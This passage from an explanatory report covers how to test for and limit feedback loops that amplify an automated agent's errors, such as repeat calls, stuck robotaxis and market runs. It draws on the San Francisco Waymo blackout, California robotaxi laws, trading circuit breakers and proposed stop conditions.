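Critics are also right that people often damp errors, as researchers in resilience engineering have long argued. A threat model that listed only the bad reactions would have left the estimate for the missing fault at 600 household-hours, three times too high, and might have led the utility to spend money on the wrong problem. For every amplifying reaction, the analyst should therefore ask who would normally correct the error and what they need to do so. In the utility's case, they need a phone line that somebody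 answers, and the repeat calls tie up the lines.

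## Testing for amplification and limiting it

Most organisations would use a small trial to check the loop gain predicted in a threat model, but that is the test most likely to miss a loop.

### Why a small trial can miss the loop

Each round of reaction passes through the people who act on the agent's output, so it adds less new error when there are fewer of them. The simplest assumption is that loop gain is proportional to the share of people who use the agent. If the gain would be 1.2 with everyone using it, it would be 0.6 with half of them using it.

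| Exposure share | Loop gain | Total error compared with the first-order error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.06 | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 0.24 | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 0.96 | 25 times |
| 100% | 1.20 | Grows every round |

A trial at 5% would show an agent whose errors hardly spread. The same agent would become unstable at a share of about 83%.

Running the small trial for longer may not be enough to show whether the error would fade or run away at full use. Suppose the total error varies by 10% from day to day for unrelated reasons. After 25 days, the analyst can say that the multiplier is probably between 1.02 and 1.10. That puts the gain between 0.02 and 0.09 at 5% use, and between 0.4 and 1.8 at full use, a range that includes both outcomes.

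The gain may not be proportional to the share of people exposed. In the grocery shop, the gain stayed near zero until the packers ran out of time, so a straight-line estimate from quiet evenings would have been far too low. Some reactions need two exposed people, such as two traders who each respond to the other's agent. The gain then depends on the square of the share, and a trial at 50% would show a gain of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Early users may also be more patient than later ones. A straight-line estimate could also be too high, because the gain may level off once nearly everyone who would complain is doing so.

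A staged launch can test the assumption that gain is proportional to share. If it is, one divided by the multiplier falls in a straight line as the share rises. In the example, this value is 0.76 at a share of 20% and 0.52 at 40%, and it reaches zero at the tipping point of 83%. If the measured values fall faster than this line, the organisation should stop expanding and find out which capacity is running out.

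The location of the 5% also matters. A company that serves 20 equal towns can give the agent to one customer in twenty everywhere, or to every customer in one town. The second trial has the same number of users but a local share of 100%, so it shows the full gain of 1.2. This works only if the loop is local. If all the towns share one call centre, repeat calls from one town are still a small part of its load. Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout relied on assistants who served the whole fleet, so a trial in one city could have missed a shortage that appears when several cities need help at once.

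### What each test can detect

| Test | Detects well | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-region trial | Local loops at full strength, including their effect on bystanders | Loops through anything the regions share |
| Switching on and off by period | Fast reactions, such as repeat calls | Habits, lost skills and other slow changes |
| Held-out group | Changes in what individuals choose or can do | Effects on a queue, road or market that both groups use |
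| Exercise with real staff | Unclear authority, unanswered phones, a fallback that nobody can operate | How the public would behave |
| Simulated people | Reactions that nobody had listed | The size of the gain, and extreme behaviour |

A whole-region trial needs more regions than most organisations would like. With six regions, there are 20 ways to choose the three that get the agent. If the choice is random and the agent has no effect, those three will have the three worst results one time in 20. With four regions, two of which get the agent, the equivalent result would happen by luck one time in six, so it would be weak evidence. A whole-region trial can also start real runaway amplification, so someone has to choose the stop condition before the trial begins.

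When an analyst switches the agent on and off, each period has to be longer than the reaction lasts. Suppose each hour of errors causes 10 extra calls in that hour, 6 in the next and 4 in the one after. With the agent always on, there would be 20 extra calls an hour. If the analyst switches it every hour, the "on" hours get 14 extra calls and the "off" hours get 6, so the apparent effect is 8. Switching it daily would show nearly all 20. A clerk's attention declines too slowly for any practical period to capture, so planted errors are a better test for that.

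### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Simulated people are language models that play customers, staff or traders. An analyst can use them to simulate a full-scale failure many times without harming anyone.

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Peng, Toubia and colleagues used survey participants' earlier answers to build a simulated copy of each person, then compared the copies with the people across 19 studies. The correlation between their answers averaged about 0.2, so the copies' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The copies also varied less than the people did. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the spread of a group's answers, and the best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

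Games in which people try to outguess each other are closer to a market or a phone queue. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money, and a player gets a bonus for requesting exactly one unit less than the other. Nearly every method tried in the paper failed to reproduce the spread of human choices.

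Training a model on human behaviour seems to help it predict people's choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues trained a model on about 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments, and it predicted new participants' choices better than most specialised psychological models. But those participants mostly made choices alone, without other people reacting to the same mistake.

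The 2026 studies described earlier are more directly relevant. Models misjudged how much repeat calls would rise, and they were steadier than people in the beer game and the trading experiment. The newest models may do better, but these results suggest that simulated people are too alike and too calm, which hides amplification. If real traders stop buying at falls of 4%, 6% and 8%, and the simulated ones all stop at 10%, the simulated market still looks safe after a 4% fall, when some real traders have already stopped buying.

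Simulation is therefore most useful for finding reactions to add to the list and for discarding limits that fail even with calm people. Before relying on its numbers, the analyst should have it replay an event too recent to be in the models' training data, such as last month's storm, and compare the simulated repeat rates with the real ones.

### Exercises with real staff

San Francisco asked California's utilities commission in February 2026 to make robotaxi companies prepare for the next blackout. The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, proposed that each company write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet, consult the affected agencies, and update the plan as the fleet grows. Each company would then test its plan with city staff in tabletop exercises, where people talk through a scenario, and in on-road exercises if the city requests them. The city wanted a requirement because,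 in its experience, companies cooperate most while a permit decision is pending.

The two kinds of exercise find different faults. A tabletop exercise can show that nobody knows who may order the cars off the road. It would probably not have revealed the 53-minute call, since nobody at the table waits on hold. A simple test of the hotline might have missed it too, because the dispatchers rang only about six times an hour, which a hotline could easily handle on a normal day. To reveal such a delay, an exercise has to give the company many stuck cars and the hotline many callers at the same time, and the callers should ring back when they get no answer.

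Realistic exercises also need data. The city wanted details of the December stoppages partly because planners often base tabletop exercises on past events.

The California Public Utilities Commission has not taken up the request so far. None of the orders in its proposed decision of September 2026 requires emergency plans or exercises. In Texas, by contrast, new rules will require driverless fleets to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that a federal bill introduced in July would set national standards for keeping such vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. A written plan is better than none, but it does not guarantee a good response. London's ambulance service had a plan for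 26 October 1992, and its dispatch still broke down.

### Circuit breakers

The five-second halt of May 2010 covered only futures, and individual shares went on falling. US regulators introduced pauses for individual shares that June, and replaced them with price bands from 2013. For most of the day, nobody can trade a large company's shares more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, which rules out sales at a penny. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes on every exchange, so impatient sellers can't move to another one.

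Trading pauses had a serious side effect on 24 August 2015, when prices fell sharply at the opening. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a report by SEC staff, counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Market makers work out a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds. With many of those shares paused, some market makers couldn't do so and offered worse prices, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Each pause was reasonable on its own, but together they removed information that other traders needed.

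Traders may also rush to sell before a halt stops them from trading, which economists call the magnet effect. In the best-known example, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January 2016, the market reached the first limit, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days. Prices might have fallen that far anyway, so the episode alone doesn't prove that traders rushed to sell because of the rule.

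Research on whether trading halts and price limits calm markets is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a theoretical paper, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show that a halt can make prices more volatile as they approach the limit that triggers it, which makes the halt more likely. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan sped up as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower limit. In Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found that prices tended to slow down and turn back. After halts stopped the whole US market four times in March 2020, a working group of exchanges and financial firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, though its members had helped to design them.

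The difference probably lies in what people lose. A seller loses little from a short pause followed by an auction, but if the market closes for the day, anyone who hasn't sold yet has to wait until it reopens. Similarly, if a utility announces that it will stop accepting repair requests once 500 are waiting, people will hurry to submit theirs before the limit. They have less reason to hurry under a rule that briefly slows everyone.

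A physical system also needs a safe state to stop in. When Waymo suspended its service during the blackout, the cars that were already stuck stayed in the road. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company agreed on a Sunday night to pause service from Monday because of heavy rain and unusually high tides. Unlike a blackout, a forecast storm gives a company time to bring its cars in.

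A stop can also be partial. California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off freeways that month as an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The order left Waymo's city service running. Some trips presumably moved onto city streets, so anyone who orders a partial stop should check what it adds to the operations that continue.

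### Spare human capacity

Adding staff can break a feedback loop that involves a queue, but a fixed ratio of staff to machines is a poor way to decide how many to add. An early version of SB 1246, a California bill on robotaxis, would have required one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the ratio was not tied to measures such as requests for help per hour.

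An invented example supports the objection. Suppose 800 cars each need a minute of help every two hours, which keeps about seven assistants busy. In a blackout, each car needs that help every ten minutes, which keeps 80 assistants busy. A ratio of one assistant to three cars would require 267 assistants, over three times what the blackout needs. Waymo's ratio in early 2026, about one to 43, would provide 19, which is more than enough for an ordinary day but far too few for the blackout. The peak rate of requests is more useful than a fixed ratio, and the company can find it only by testing the conditions of a bad day.

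The final law instead requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions from July 2028, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This doesn't guarantee that there will be enough assistants to handle those sessions. Companies must also send a local technician immediately when emergency staff ask for one, and the state must publish guidelines on reasonable response times.

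Spare capacity is expensive and tends to disappear. A company that adds cars until its assistants are busy again has used it up. On-call staff are cheaper, but in the blackout the suspension came less than an hour after requests surged, so assistants who needed an hour to start work would have been too late. Idle staff may also lose practice.

### The 30-second rule

AB 1777, a California law passed in 2024, requires driverless car companies to keep some people available to first responders. According to a California State Assembly analysis, companies have had to maintain a dedicated emergency phone line and put a two-way voice device in every driverless car since 1 July 2026. KQED says the law requires that first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds, and the California DMV's April rules set the same limit for answering their calls.

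During the blackout, the dispatchers spent 156 minutes on their 31 calls. They were on hold for a large majority of that time. At 30 seconds per call, they would have waited less than 16 minutes in total, so the rule would have saved them at least an hour.

The time from the first call until the road is clear is a better measure than how fast the company answers, because answering the phone doesn't move the car. A company could pick up within 30 seconds and put the caller back on hold, much as delivery riders marked orders as delivered while still waiting for a lift. If the same people answer calls and free the cars, answering faster could even delay freeing the cars. The law had been in force for only three days when the July 4 gridlock happened, and the mayor then asked for proof that the systems could cope with large incidents, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

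SB 1246 comes closer to measuring this by requiring companies to report response times to the state every quarter. The state will publish summaries. Courts will be able to fine a company up to $10,000 if its vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late in December might have led to such a fine, but the threshold gives companies little reason to shorten delays of less than 30 minutes, which could still be fatal.

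### Slowing the agent and limiting its reach

Limiting how fast an agent acts gives people time to notice an error and spreads out their reactions. Suppose a utility's agent texts 12,000 customers, 5% of them call within the hour, and the call centre can take 200 calls an hour beyond its usual load. If the agent sends all the messages at once, 600 customers call and 400 are still waiting at the end of the hour. If it spreads the messages over three hours, the call centre gets 200 extra calls an hour and no queue forms. The utility can also cancel the last 8,000 messages if it finds that the first 4,000 were wrong.

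With a cap, the last customers hear nothing for up to three hours, and some will ring because of the silence. Delayed actions can also accumulate and run all at once when someone lifts the cap, so raising it gradually is safer.

Limiting exposure share reduces the loop gain itself. In October 2026, San Francisco kept Waymo and Zoox cars out of the Presidio and much of the Marina and Embarcadero during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. Such geofencing was already common at large events, but KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that it was new for Fleet Week. The change followed the July 4 fireworks, when more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show. The city also added public transport and discouraged driving, so a smooth weekend would be only weak evidence that the geofence worked.

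Smith, the law professor who analysed the blackout jams, told ABC7 that such bans can work for a short time but can't be permanent, because night cleaners and emergency room staff need to get to and from work. Officials also need a quick way to send a ban to the cars. At the March hearing, city officials wanted their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to it. The April rules let local emergency officials send geofencing orders electronically, which should be much faster than a phone call.

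### Status messages

People often repeat a request because they don't know whether anyone is dealing with it. During the blackout, a dispatcher who had asked Waymo to move a car blocking an ambulance called again 27 minutes later to ask when Waymo's crew would arrive. A message with the arrival time would have made the second call unnecessary. SB 1246 will similarly require a company with a fleetwide failure to tell local dispatchers immediately where its vehicles are and what state they are in.

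Messages to the public can prompt new calls, so the choice of recipients matters. In the power utility example, lowering the repeat rate from 30% to 20% prevents about 107 calls an hour. If the utility does this by texting 10,000 households and 1% of them call in response, it causes 100 new calls and gains almost nothing. Texting only the people who have already called would keep most of the benefit.

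The message also has to be correct, and it shouldn't come from the agent that made the original error. A range such as "between 6 and 8 p.m." will be wrong less often than an exact time, though a very wide range isn't useful. When staff don't know, a promise to call back may be enough. Under AB 1609, a California law signed in September, large businesses must try in good faith to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes of a request or else schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). A customer with an appointment has less reason to call again, as long as the business keeps it.

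### A practised manual fallback

A fallback is useful only if it doesn't depend on the resource that has run out. San Francisco firefighters who meet a stopped robotaxi first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away. During the blackout, the second step relied on the company, which was already overloaded.

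The steering wheel is therefore an important safeguard. SFMTA told the commission that responders have moved many stalled cars using the controls inside, and warned that vehicles they would have to tow could do much more harm. Some newer robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. For those, SB 1246 requires remote staff to be able to put the vehicle in neutral, move it as a responder directs, or switch it off. That helps with one stuck car, but in a mass failure responders would again have to wait for remote staff.

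Manual controls also take practice. In August 2025, a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into and move a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, according to a statement by Senator Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. The law provides for police training on such vehicles, but the training will be voluntary.

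An organisation can test its fallback by switching the agent off for an hour without much warning, first at a quiet time and later at a busy one. The drill will cause some delay. Each shift needs a turn, because the staff who take part in one drill may not be the ones on duty during a real failure. If managers cancel the drill because the work falls too far behind, the organisation doesn't have a fallback.

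### Choosing when to stop

Limits apply while the agent is running. One such limit is a stop condition, a measured level at which someone must pause the agent, reduce its reach or return to an earlier version.

A stopping condition that is too sensitive will cause false alarms. If an hourly check has a 1% chance of crossing the level by luck, it will stop the agent about seven times a month. Requiring two bad hours in a row cuts this to about once a year, or somewhat more often because bad hours tend to cluster. It also gives the error an extra hour to grow, which is acceptable when a round of reaction takes a day but not when it takes a minute.

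Reducing exposure can stop an error from growing without switching the agent off. In the first example, cutting the exposure share from 100% to 50% would lower the gain from 1.2 to 0.6, so the error would settle. Restarting at 50% is safer than restarting at 100% for the same reason.

The levels in this table are starting points, and each organisation should replace them with its own measurements.

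| Reaction | Test | Limit | Stop condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ask again | Switch the agent on and off by day | Status messages to people who have already asked; spare call takers | Repeat rate above the warning level for two hours: stop sending exact times |
| Emergency staff and bystanders have to deal with stuck machines | Live exercise with the hotline already busy | Geofencing; a direct line; controls that responders can use | Any emergency crew blocked for five minutes: clear the area and start no new trips there |
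| Reviewers approve without checking | Planted errors | Fewer approvals per person; an independent second check | Reviewers catch under 80% of planted serious errors: approval alone no longer allows the agent to act |
| Staff quietly repair errors | Planted errors; compare the agent's output with the final result | A cap on the agent's volume; protected reporting | Repairs take more time than managers have set aside: reduce the volume |
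| Workers rush or game a target | Whole-district trial | A minimum time that doesn't depend on recent speeds | A lawful worker can't meet the target: restore the previous one |
| Traders sell or withdraw together | Exercise in several rounds with real traders | Price bands on every exchange; risk rules that differ between agents | Price stuck at the edge of its band: brief pause, then an auction |
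| The system learns from reactions it caused | Held-out random group | Correct the data for what people saw | The groups move further apart after two retrainings: return to the earlier version |
| Staff lose the skill to work alone | Unannounced hour without the agent | Regular practice on every shift | Staff can't keep up with urgent work: don't expand the agent's role |
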